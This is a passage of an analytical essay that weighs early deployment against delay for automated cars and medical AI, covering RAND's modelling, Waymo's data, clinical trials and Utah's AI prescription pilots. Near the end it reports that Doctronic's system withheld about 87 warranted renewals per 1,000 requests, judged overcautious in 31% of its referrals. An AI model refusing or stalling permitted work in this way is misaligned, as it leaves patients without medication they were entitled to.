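where *M* is total mileage and *a* is the share of it that automated cars drive. All four quantities change over time. Subtracting these deaths from those in the future without automated cars, and adding up the years, gives the lives saved.

RAND published two worked cases:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
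| Safety at release, against human drivers | 10% better | nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | by release |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The cars introduced later spread faster because buyers trust them more, but they never catch up. Kalra and Groves also assume that the software learns from the miles it drives, so cars in wide use improve faster than a small test fleet.

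Most of the difference between the two cases comes from the earlier start, and very little from the 10% margin. If adoption rises in a straight line and total mileage stays constant, automated cars will have driven 24 years' worth of all US mileage by 2070 in the early case and 12 years' worth in the late one. That two-to-one ratio is close to RAND's ratio of lives saved. In the early case, only about 7% of the lives saved come from the years before 2035, when the cars are still improving.

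The harm from waiting therefore depends mainly on how long the wait is. By the same rough calculation, if developers could make the cars 90% safer by 2025 using only tests and small fleets, and buyers then adopted them over 30 years, the later release would save slightly more lives than the one in 2020. Kalra and Groves found no such case among the conditions they explored. In the long term, waiting led at best to about as many deaths as early release, and at worst to over half a million more. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early release would save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, though it also quotes the researchers as saying that short-term savings can reach hundreds of thousands.

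RAND ran 500 scenarios, and early release led to fewer deaths over the long term in all of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers chose the range of assumptions and used the same model for every run. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

### The assumptions nine years later

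Adoption has been far slower than in RAND's early case. If automated cars' share of US mileage had risen in a straight line towards 80% in 2060, it would have reached about 12% by 2026. New products usually start more slowly than that, but all the driverless miles Waymo had driven by June 2026 come to less than 0.01% of one year's US driving. Waymo's cars are also taxis that it runs in a few cities, while RAND had imagined cars that people buy. The United States has no approval process that a vehicle must pass before release, as Koopman and Widen point out, so a strict federal threshold can't explain the delay.

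The assumption about learning has held up better in one respect, since Waymo's crash and injury rates are 68% to 82% below human rates, roughly the level that RAND's stricter policies would have required before deployment. But Waymo reached that level with a small fleet, which makes it less likely that developers need millions of cars on the road to make them much safer than human drivers, at least on the urban streets where Waymo mostly drives.

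Improvement is not guaranteed either. David Zipper's Bloomberg article *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) describes a December 2025 Waymo recall over cars that drove past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed software update might have been responsible. Waymo declined to address that possibility directly and said it rigorously tests every major update.

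In the model, automated cars can also increase travel. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026) reports a University of Texas at Arlington meta-analysis of 26 earlier papers, which predicts about 6% more driving if US cities shift to automated cars. If every car were automated and 10% safer, 6% more driving would cut the reduction in deaths from 10% to less than 5%. If the cars were 90% safer, the extra driving would barely change the reduction.

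Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could "grind the industry to a halt", and concluded that the right threshold was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. Her warning was partly right. A crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian helped lead General Motors to close Cruise the following year, but the industry survived and Waymo expanded.

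### Releasing a system that is still worse

People who argue against delay often conflate two claims. The first is that a system may be deployed once it is safer than human drivers. The second is that it may be deployed while it is still more dangerous, because use will improve it and the later gains will outweigh the early losses. *The Enemy of Good* supports only the first, since even its most permissive policy requires cars to be 10% safer than human drivers. Kalra had raised both in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). She thought it sensible to allow driverless cars once people judged them safer than the average driver, and added that a "not quite there" standard might save even more lives if developers used early deployment to improve quickly.

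Releasing a system that is worse than human drivers can, on paper, prevent far more deaths than it causes. Suppose automated cars are 20% more dangerous than human drivers and drive 1% of US miles for three years. With 40,000 road deaths a year, this adds 80 deaths a year, or 240 in all, because the cars drive few miles while they are most dangerous. If the experience makes a mature system arrive a year sooner, and that system is 80% safer than human drivers and drives half of all miles, the earlier arrival saves 16,000 lives.

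But a 10% chance of a backlash that delays the mature system by five years would cause 8,000 more deaths on average. If the one-year gain had only a 50% chance of happening, the expected deaths and lives saved would be roughly equal. Nobody has measured either probability. The gain also counts only if developers couldn't have learned the same things from simulation and from test cars with a human ready to take over.

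In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra compares self-driving cars to new human drivers, whom we allow on the road at a fairly low standard because they need practice. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman questions the comparison. Young drivers are a small share of all drivers, they mature within a few years, and more experienced drivers often compensate for their mistakes. If every car in a city drove like an 18-year-old, the roads could become much more dangerous, perhaps for a long time.

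Koopman and Widen object that a developer who releases a worse system exposes people on the road today to extra risk for the benefit of future road users, a risk transfer they call ethically controversial. They also ask how heavily to discount that benefit, since it comes later and may never come. They mention the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, after far fewer miles than human drivers average per death.

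*Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* presents the developers' view. They believe they must test on public roads, and they know this exposes people who never agreed to it to a small risk, but success could save immense numbers of lives. The argument has some force because present and future road users are largely the same people. A 30-year-old who accepts slightly more danger this year may avoid several times as much by the age of 50. An 80-year-old probably won't, and neither will anyone who dies in the first three years. This uneven benefit doesn't prove that the trade is always wrong, but it means that saving many lives in the future isn't enough to justify it.

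The two claims are hard to distinguish in practice because a regulator sees only an estimate of the margin. Suppose the best estimate is that a car is 10% safer than human drivers, with a 95% interval from 20% more dangerous to 40% safer. The car then has about a one in four chance of being more dangerous, and a regulator who believes they are applying the first claim may be applying the second. For deaths, the uncertainty at launch is even greater. Kalra calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it merely matches human drivers. Driving day and night, 100 cars would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, and 10,000 cars would take six weeks.

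### Do deaths from delay count the same?

The case for early release compares deaths that automated cars cause with deaths that regulators allow by keeping the cars off the road. Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In one case from Philippa Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), rescuers hurrying to save five people leave one person elsewhere to die. In another, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Most people accept leaving the one person to die but reject driving over the trapped person, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Foot explains this by arguing that the right not to suffer interference is stronger than the right to receive help.

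Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, reply that the difference comes from other features of such cases. James Rachels, in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead for an inheritance. One drowns his cousin in the bath, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and watches. Rachels thought the men were equally bad and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. His example is persuasive about these two men, but both want the child to die, so it doesn't show that the distinction is irrelevant when a company sells a car that it expects to save lives.

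The distinction can carry some weight without being a veto. Let a death the system causes count *w* times as much as a death it prevents. In the imaginary region where automation prevents 90 deaths and causes 40, release is still the better choice if *w* is below 90/40, or 2.25. If the system prevents only 50 deaths and causes 40, *w* has to be below 1.25. So a moderate belief in the distinction has little effect on the case for a system with a large margin and few new victims, but it can rule out releasing one that is only slightly safer than humans. That belief is a principled reason to ask for more than 10%.

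The distinction between causing deaths and allowing them is weaker when the decision-maker is a regulator. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005) that governments can't rely on it as individuals do, because a government always chooses between policies, including the status quo. This argument fits road traffic well. The state builds the roads and licenses human drivers, so it has already permitted the driving that causes deaths while automated vehicles are delayed. Whether the regulator approves or delays these vehicles, it permits the driving that causes deaths but doesn't do it.

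Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that once fully autonomous vehicles pose a lower risk to third parties than human drivers do, the moral case turns against human driving. If they are right, a regulator who holds these vehicles back is protecting human driving even though it is dangerous.

A regulator still has reasons for caution that don't depend on the distinction. Kalra noted in 2016 that manufacturers might make cars only as safe as the rules require. The regulator also needs the public to trust its approvals, because a scandal over one bad licence can delay better systems later. But both reasons are about consequences, so the regulator has to weigh them against the deaths from delay. Premise 4 is therefore fairly convincing for regulators, provided that the system is safer and the regulator's refusal is what keeps it off the road. It is less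 convincing for a manufacturer, because its own product kills the new victims.

### The margin people ask for

Surveys suggest that the public wants far more than a 10% reduction in risk. Liu and colleagues (2018) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving or human-driven vehicles. As Koopman and Widen report, a self-driving car four to five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, while broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. These levels correspond to risk reductions of 75% to 80% and 99%. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would just meet the tolerable level. Its 95% reduction in serious injuries, about a twentyfold improvement, is still far short of the level needed for broad acceptance.

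Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, examined why people demand such high safety from self-driving cars. In three studies with more than 4,500 participants, they identified two biases. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. The better-than-average effect means that people who believe they drive better than most see little benefit in a car that is only somewhat safer than the average driver. The researchers warned that these biases are hard to overcome and could delay a technology that saves lives.

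The second bias is partly reasonable. Most people can be safer than the mean driver, though not the median, because a small group of very dangerous drivers raises the mean risk. If sober drivers have a death rate about 29% below average, as estimated earlier, a sober driver would take on more risk by switching to a car only 10% safer than the average driver, and would be right to refuse.

Uncertainty also justifies a larger margin. If a regulator's estimate could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points, an estimated margin of 10% offers little assurance, while one of 40% probably means the car is safer. A software fault can also affect a whole fleet at once, which past averages may not reflect. Koopman adds in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that people reasonably care about who gets hurt and whether the car was breaking the law at the time. He would address these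 concerns with separate requirements, such as obeying road rules, rather than simply raising the margin. Once a system meets those requirements and is no worse than human drivers on average, he writes, deployment should not wait for further improvement on that average.

None of these reasons comes close to justifying a demand for a hundredfold improvement. That demand would keep a system off the road even when there is no serious doubt that it saves lives, including those of careful drivers. Survey answers are also a poor guide to what people do. Zipper notes that many San Francisco residents pay more for a Waymo than for a ride with a human driver. These riders clearly haven't waited for a hundredfold improvement, though they may be paying for comfort and privacy, and pedestrians have made no such choice.

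### Do rules for robotaxis cost lives?

Commentators now often imply that rules which slow down robotaxis are killing people. Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, cites the Economist, which concluded that robotaxis "are almost certainly saving lives", and a neurosurgeon who wrote in the New York Times of a "public health imperative" to expand them. Zipper rejects the argument for three reasons.

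He first denies that anyone knows robotaxis are safer. When he wrote in January 2026, Waymo had driven about 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, though it was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that this is a higher death rate per mile than American drivers have, at about one death every 80 million miles. The comparison is weak evidence, because at the human rate one would expect 1.6 deaths over Waymo's distance and would see two or more almost half the time. Raifman himself agreed that Waymo had not driven far enough for clear conclusions, and Koopman estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

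Other experts told Zipper that Waymo drives mostly on slower streets, and that outsiders don't know how often remote staff help the cars. Waymo replied that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. The experts' objections are good reasons to doubt claims about deaths or freeways. They weaken the evidence on injuries less, since IIHS left freeways out of its comparison and still found a large difference.

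Zipper's second reason is extra driving. If automated cars are 20% safer but increase total driving by 30%, crashes rise by 4%. His arithmetic is correct if automated cars do all the driving. With the 6% increase from the Texas meta-analysis, however, the same cars would reduce crashes by 15%. Extra driving is a strong objection to releasing cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, but a weak one when they are as safe as Waymo's appear to be.

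Finally, Zipper argues that there are cheaper ways to save the same lives. Governments could require technology that stops drivers from exceeding the speed limit, restrict the size of SUVs, install traffic cameras, and build roundabouts and protected bike lanes. Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. He also fears that politicians will use the promise of automation as an excuse to put off unpopular measures, and that the industry will use it to win federal laws that stop cities and states from managing self-driving cars.

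These alternatives don't justify banning a safer car, since a city can both build roundabouts and license robotaxis, as Zipper accepts. But they weaken the accusation that robotaxi rules kill people. If a government is responsible for every death that an available measure would have prevented, it is also responsible for the deaths that speed limiters and traffic cameras would have prevented, and those measures could start sooner and cost far less.

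## The argument for medical AI

Like Rosekind on driving, advocates of medical AI argue that people die while we wait for a perfect machine. One of the best known is Charlotte Blease, a philosopher by training who works at Uppsala University and Harvard Medical School. In *Could AI Save More Lives Than a Real Doctor?*, she argues that doctors do their best but have biases and too little time to keep up with research, that their errors cause many deaths, and that AI might do better. ICT&health's *Why medicine won’t make it without AI doctors* (2025) puts the deaths from misdiagnosis at hundreds of thousands a year.

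She is also concerned with people who see no doctor. *The chatbot will see you now* (Irish Times, 2025) introduces her work by citing research on staffing in Ireland, where retirements could leave areas such as east Clare and east Mayo without a general practitioner.

The number of deaths from misdiagnosis shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how much AI would help. A machine might miss the same cancers, or send healthy people for surgery. Blease accepts that accuracy has limits. In a message about her book *Dr Bot*, she asks what use an accurate system is to patients who lack electricity or the medicines they need. In *AI saves more lives than doctors* (Hulth, 2025), she says it would be "unforgivable to delay the debate", which is a milder demand than deployment. According to a critical review in the New Statesman (2025), the book goes further and concludes that AI can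 and should replace doctors, at least in primary care. The review calls that idea dangerous.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made a more specific case in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They expect AI to be ready to handle "some, maybe many" clinical workflows without a doctor by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who checks its work will tend to make the care worse. Neal Khosla runs the AI healthcare company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI, so both have money at stake.

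### Three baselines

Blease's two points rely on different baselines. When she writes about doctors' errors, she compares AI with a clinician, and when she writes about places with no doctor, the alternative is no care. Emanuel and his co-authors add a third, a clinician who uses the AI. The verdict on one and the same system can differ between them, as in this imaginary example of 1,000 patients with a serious illness, 80 of whom come to harm if AI alone looks after them:

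| What the patients would otherwise have | Harmed without AI alone | Harmed with AI alone | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| A clinician using the AI | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| No care | 300 | 80 | −220 |

In most health systems, some patients see a clinician and others see nobody. If 800 of the patients would see a clinician and 200 would see nobody, 140 would come to harm. Replacing the clinicians with AI that sees all 1,000 patients would cut this to 80. Giving the AI to the clinicians, and using it alone only for the 200 who would otherwise see nobody, would cut it to 64. A shortage of doctors in east Clare is therefore a good reason to use autonomous AI there, but not in a Dublin hospital.

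All this assumes that a clinician using the AI does better than the AI alone, which Emanuel and his co-authors deny. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that combined humans with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Where humans were better on their own, adding AI improved the result, but where the AI was better, adding a human made it worse. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. One proposed reason is that people, especially highly trained experts, override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate.

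Other evidence favours combining doctors with AI. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on 2,100 realistic cases. Groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, but mixed groups of humans and AI beat both, because humans and AI made different mistakes. This is compatible with the studies in which AI alone did best, since pooling separate opinions can cancel out errors, but a doctor with a veto may overrule correct answers. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) adds that many participants in those studies had never used such systems before. Practice may help them, so the evidence doesn't yet settle whether removing the doctor would reduce harm.

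"No care" is hard to define because it covers several situations. Many people who can't get an appointment have complaints that would clear up without treatment, so doing nothing is close to harmless for them. Others get care late. Sian Tsuei, a Canadian health researcher interviewed in Harvard Griffin GSAS's *Will Medical AI Do More Harm Than Good?*, imagines a parent whose child can't see a doctor for three months and who therefore finds AI good enough. The same page cites a March 2026 survey in which one in three Americans said they consult AI for medical information. For them, the alternative to a licensed medical AI may be an ordinary chatbot that nobody has approved for medical use.

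Cheap consultations can also induce additional use, as robotaxis do. Someone who would never have seen a doctor about a mild headache may ask an AI, which may recommend a scan, and the scan may find something harmless that leads to a biopsy. The risk balance should include any resulting harm, even if the AI gives better advice than a doctor would have.

### Diagnosis from written cases

Most of the evidence for superhuman diagnosis comes from written cases with known answers. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) uses several AI agents to imitate a team of doctors who discuss a case and order tests. Microsoft reported in 2025 that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%.

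*AI vs doctors*, a commentary by Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy on the BMJ Leader blog, objects that the physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues as they would at work. The journal had published the cases because they were unusual and difficult, and 21 generalists are too few to represent the profession. Microsoft's study had not yet been peer reviewed.

These objections make the 20% nearly useless as a baseline, though they don't prove that the AI is worse than a normal doctor. In practice, a generalist who saw such a patient would look things up and refer the patient to a specialist. The score also can't be converted into an estimate of harm, because it gives the same penalty for missing a slow illness that a later visit would reveal as for missing one that kills overnight. And since every case has a diagnosis to find, the test can't measure how often the system would wrongly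 diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

The JAMA essay cites similar results. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real-world cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who reviewed 302 of them. Google's AMIE, a chatbot for medical interviews, held 159 consultations with simulated patients, and physicians rated how it drew out the patient's complaint favourably in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human doctors. Carvalho and her colleagues reply with a 2025 analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI was right 52.1% of the time, about as often as non-specialists and less often than experts. Much of that research tested older models, and Medical Economics notes that most published studies don't cover the reasoning models available since late 2024. The average therefore probably understates what current systems can do, although the results on hard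 cases exaggerate their advantage over doctors.

A 2026 study in Science by Brodeur and colleagues came closer to clinical practice by giving OpenAI's o1 model the records of fewer than 80 real patients from a Boston emergency department and asking for a diagnosis at several points from arrival to admission. Two experienced physicians worked from the same text, and other doctors graded the answers without knowing their source. With the information available at arrival, o1 was right or very close for about two thirds of the patients, while the physicians were for roughly half.

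The result is more convincing than a score on journal cases because nobody had edited these records into a diagnostic puzzle. But the gap was only about a dozen patients, and the physicians could not see or examine any of them. The model's answers also had no effect on treatment, so the study measured wrong diagnoses but not any injuries they might cause.

### Trials in clinics and screening programmes

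To measure harm, researchers have to let the system influence care. Tsuei says that most of the AI devices he has seen in the literature that deal directly with patients or guide clinical decisions have not been tested in a randomised trial. The JAMA essay cites one exception, a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to help adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients under standard care. Faster dose adjustment benefits patients, although it does not establish that they will have fewer complications or deaths.

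A much larger study took place in Nairobi, where Penda Health runs primary care clinics. Penda's AI assistant, built on an OpenAI model, reads the clinician's notes during the visit and interrupts only if it finds a likely mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

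The study, in which OpenAI took part, counted errors in records, not injuries. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report later that they were not feeling better. Reducing errors may still prevent serious harm too rare to appear in such a follow-up. Tsuei mentions a more recent randomised trial in Nature in which clinicians who used AI during primary care visits also gave better care. Both studies support giving AI to clinicians but can't support replacing them, since the clinician examined the patient and made the decision in every visit.

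The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

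The final results, published in the Lancet in 2026, concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two rounds of screening after the first found nothing. They are a good measure of harm because many are cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening is not appreciably worse, and it did. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers that came to light, compared with 73.8% without it, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

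The MASAI trial meets several standards that the evidence on robotaxis could not. It randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, used the care they would otherwise have received as the baseline, and followed them long enough to count the cancers that screening missed. But radiologists read the mammograms in both groups, so this too is evidence about clinicians using AI rather than AI alone.

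### A screening example

Detecting more cancers does not necessarily reduce harm, because a test can also give false alarms. According to Berz, 1% of women without symptoms or a family history have breast cancer, and a routine mammogram detects 90% of those cases but gives a false alarm to 9% of the women without cancer. Among 10,000 women, it therefore finds 90 cancers, misses 10 and gives 891 false alarms. Only about 9% of the women with a positive result have cancer.

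Suppose an AI system finds 96 of the 100 cancers but raises the rate of false alarms to 10%, or 990 women. It finds 6 more cancers and raises 99 more false alarms. Some of the 6 may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they grow too slowly ever to trouble the patient. If 2 of them are, then 4 women may gain from earlier treatment, 2 have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy, and 99 have further tests and some anxious weeks.

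The balance depends on the weights, as it did with minor and fatal crashes. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, an unnecessary treatment as 50 units of harm, and a useful early detection as 100 units of benefit. The net harm is then 99 + 100 − 400, or −201, and the system has a positive balance. If an unnecessary treatment and a useful early detection each count as 40 instead, the net harm is 99 + 80 − 160, or +19, and the system does more harm than good even though it finds more cancer.

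The software helps some women and harms others, but if it is equally accurate for everyone, the German commission's comparison with vaccination applies, because no woman knows beforehand which group she will be in. A woman who cares greatly about avoiding a missed cancer can also accept more false alarms than one who doesn't.

In MASAI, the trade-off was far better than in the example. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, with almost the same number of false alarms. Overdiagnosis is harder to judge. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 must be cancers that would have come to light in a later round or never. Finding a cancer earlier can save a life, but finding one that would never have come to light only does harm. Researchers would need to follow the women through further rounds to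 find out how many of each there were.

### When the patient uses the AI alone

An autonomous system has no doctor in the loop, but a patient still has to interact with it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues tested how much this matters. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use.

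When the researchers entered the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and they did no better than people without the models at naming a condition or choosing what to do. Some left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but didn't recognise it among several.

The trial found no gain from using a chatbot, although a regulator who looked only at the written cases might have concluded that a chatbot was far safer than a worried person with a search engine. The participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill. The models also dated from 2024, and newer ones that ask better questions may narrow the gap between the two results. But the trial undermines a common form of the no-care argument, which treats the model's accuracy as if it were the patient's outcome.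 The count of 80 people harmed under AI alone in the earlier table has to include those who misread good advice.

### How regulators weigh an AI device

Medical device regulators already weigh benefits against risks, but they seldom ask whether a device performs better than a doctor. In the United States, makers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. This resembles GAMAB, the French railway rule, with an older device as the baseline. For high-risk devices and new kinds of device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. Its reviewers consider how large, likely and lasting each benefit is, how severe and frequent the harms are, and how uncertain the evidence is. They also consider which alternatives patients have and how much risk patients are willing to accept.

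Assessing a screening tool means looking at missed cancers and false alarms separately before weighing them together. The FDA can approve a plan for future updates, which lets the maker change the software within stated limits without applying again.

European law requires more than a favourable balance. The maker must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the ratio of benefit to risk, and the remaining risk must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient. According to Berz, most diagnostic AI falls into classes that an independent body must review before sale under both British and EU rules. The review covers design, risk analysis and performance. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) then judges whether a technology is effective and worth its cost, though it may never assess a device that has passed the review.

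Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, considers this difference essential when asking whether a doctor must use AI that is more accurate than doctors. She cites Froomkin and colleagues, who wrote in 2019 that malpractice law would come to require doctors to use a machine once it was demonstrably better than human diagnosticians.

She disagrees, and her argument starts from the English law of negligence. A doctor's wrong choice is negligent only if it was unreasonable. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, it is enough to act as a responsible body of medical opinion would, provided that opinion stands up to logic, a condition added by *Bolitho* in 1997. A doctor can act reasonably on a machine's advice only with good grounds for trusting it in the case at hand. Good average performance isn't enough, because the machine may be better than most doctors but worse than this one, or unreliable for this kind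 of patient. Berz cites research in which machine learning models for hospitals missed up to two thirds of critical injuries, and warns that an average can hide harm to minorities.

In her account, doctors have a duty to use an AI system only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and enough is disclosed about its data, purpose and limits for a doctor to judge whether it suits the patient. A doctor who then doesn't use the system has to explain why. The patient's refusal is a good explanation, as is evidence that the system works badly for similar patients, but a general feeling of unease is not. The doctor has a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if they can also understand, in medical terms, what it is based on.

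Berz's case against relying on the average is convincing for a system tested only on written cases, but weaker when a trial has compared outcomes in the population that the doctor treats. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings they understand poorly because trials have shown that the drugs help, and Berz says that doctors can trust drugs without knowing the fine detail because drug trials meet clear standards. If AI systems met the same standards, it would be hard to justify withholding a system that prevented many deaths just because nobody could explain its individual outputs. Explanations would still help doctors notice the patients for whom the system is wrong.

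The argument also concerns only a doctor's duty. If a health service had strong evidence for a system but never submitted it for endorsement, it could not defend itself by pointing out that no doctor was obliged to use the system.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further than any other US state towards letting AI practise medicine without a doctor. On 6 January 2026, it announced an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. A patient answers questions online, and the system checks the prescription history and possible drug interactions, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the service costs $4 and covers 190 drugs. The service excludes controlled substances and injections.

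Doctronic did not need to prove a positive risk balance first. Utah asks whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief" (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

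The company makes bolder claims than the state. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company's main evidence at the time was its own review of 500 urgent care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the physician's 99.2% of the time. Agreement with doctors can't show that a system is safer than doctors, because every disagreement counts as the machine's mistake and every shared mistake counts as a success. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing prescriptions.

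His co-founder Matt Pavelle prefers the no-care baseline. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, he says that 125,000 people in the United States die preventable deaths each year because they don't take their medicines, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths, but he counts being unable to afford the medicine among those difficulties, and a faster renewal doesn't solve that.

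The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor must approve every renewal. In the second, the company checks a 10% sample afterwards, and in the third, it checks cases at random. Becker's reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the AI may renew drugs in that class without a doctor's approval. Even if they found no dangerous renewals among those 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. For a common drug, that could mean many injuries before anyone noticed.

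Results from the first five months, published in May, come from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. After a second physician reviewed those, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to a doctor.

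For every 1,000 requests, that is about 22 renewals that neither physician supported on the information available and about 87 that the AI withheld unnecessarily. An unneeded referral may leave a patient without medication for several days, while a wrong renewal may continue a drug that has become dangerous, so the two errors need different weights. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The figures don't show how often doctors wrongly renew prescriptions, so the pilot has no clinician baseline yet.

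The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents about three months in, but also no robust evidence on benefits, because most outcome measurements belong to the later phases. Like the positive trust balance proposed for cars, Utah's approach depends on the company reporting honestly, though the state has since begun an independent review.

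The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Its members argued that a renewal is also a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects. If so, the baseline is a doctor who sometimes catches a problem during a renewal, not one who only signs a form. Measuring how often that happens would be more useful than another agreement rate. Separately, Michelle Mello of Stanford worried that a company may change its system substantially after approval without the same scrutiny.

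The state kept the programme, though HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state dropped two drugs from the list. Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase, in which a doctor approved every renewal, so the best-known example of autonomous prescribing had not yet produced any data on prescribing without a doctor.

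Utah has nevertheless expanded the experiment, announcing three more pilots in October. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes the aim as testing whether AI can widen access without replacing human medical judgement. The pilots are a second prescription-renewal service, a tool that plans pelvic floor physiotherapy, and an app from Nolla Health that prescribes for acne (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

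Nolla's app is the first in the country to start a treatment without a doctor writing the prescription. It may choose only among eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so even a fairly high error rate would do limited harm. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they are issued. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. If one prescription in 500 were seriously wrong and the app wrote 1,000 a month, a 10% check would have only about a 19% chance of including a faulty one. That may be good enough for acne cream, but not for the heart and psychiatric drugs that a renewal service handles.

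## The argument for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that takes actions with tools on someone's behalf. Unlike a chatbot, which can tell a customer how to get a refund, an agent with access to the payment system can issue it. The usual argument for agents is that they make fewer mistakes than people who do the same kind of work.

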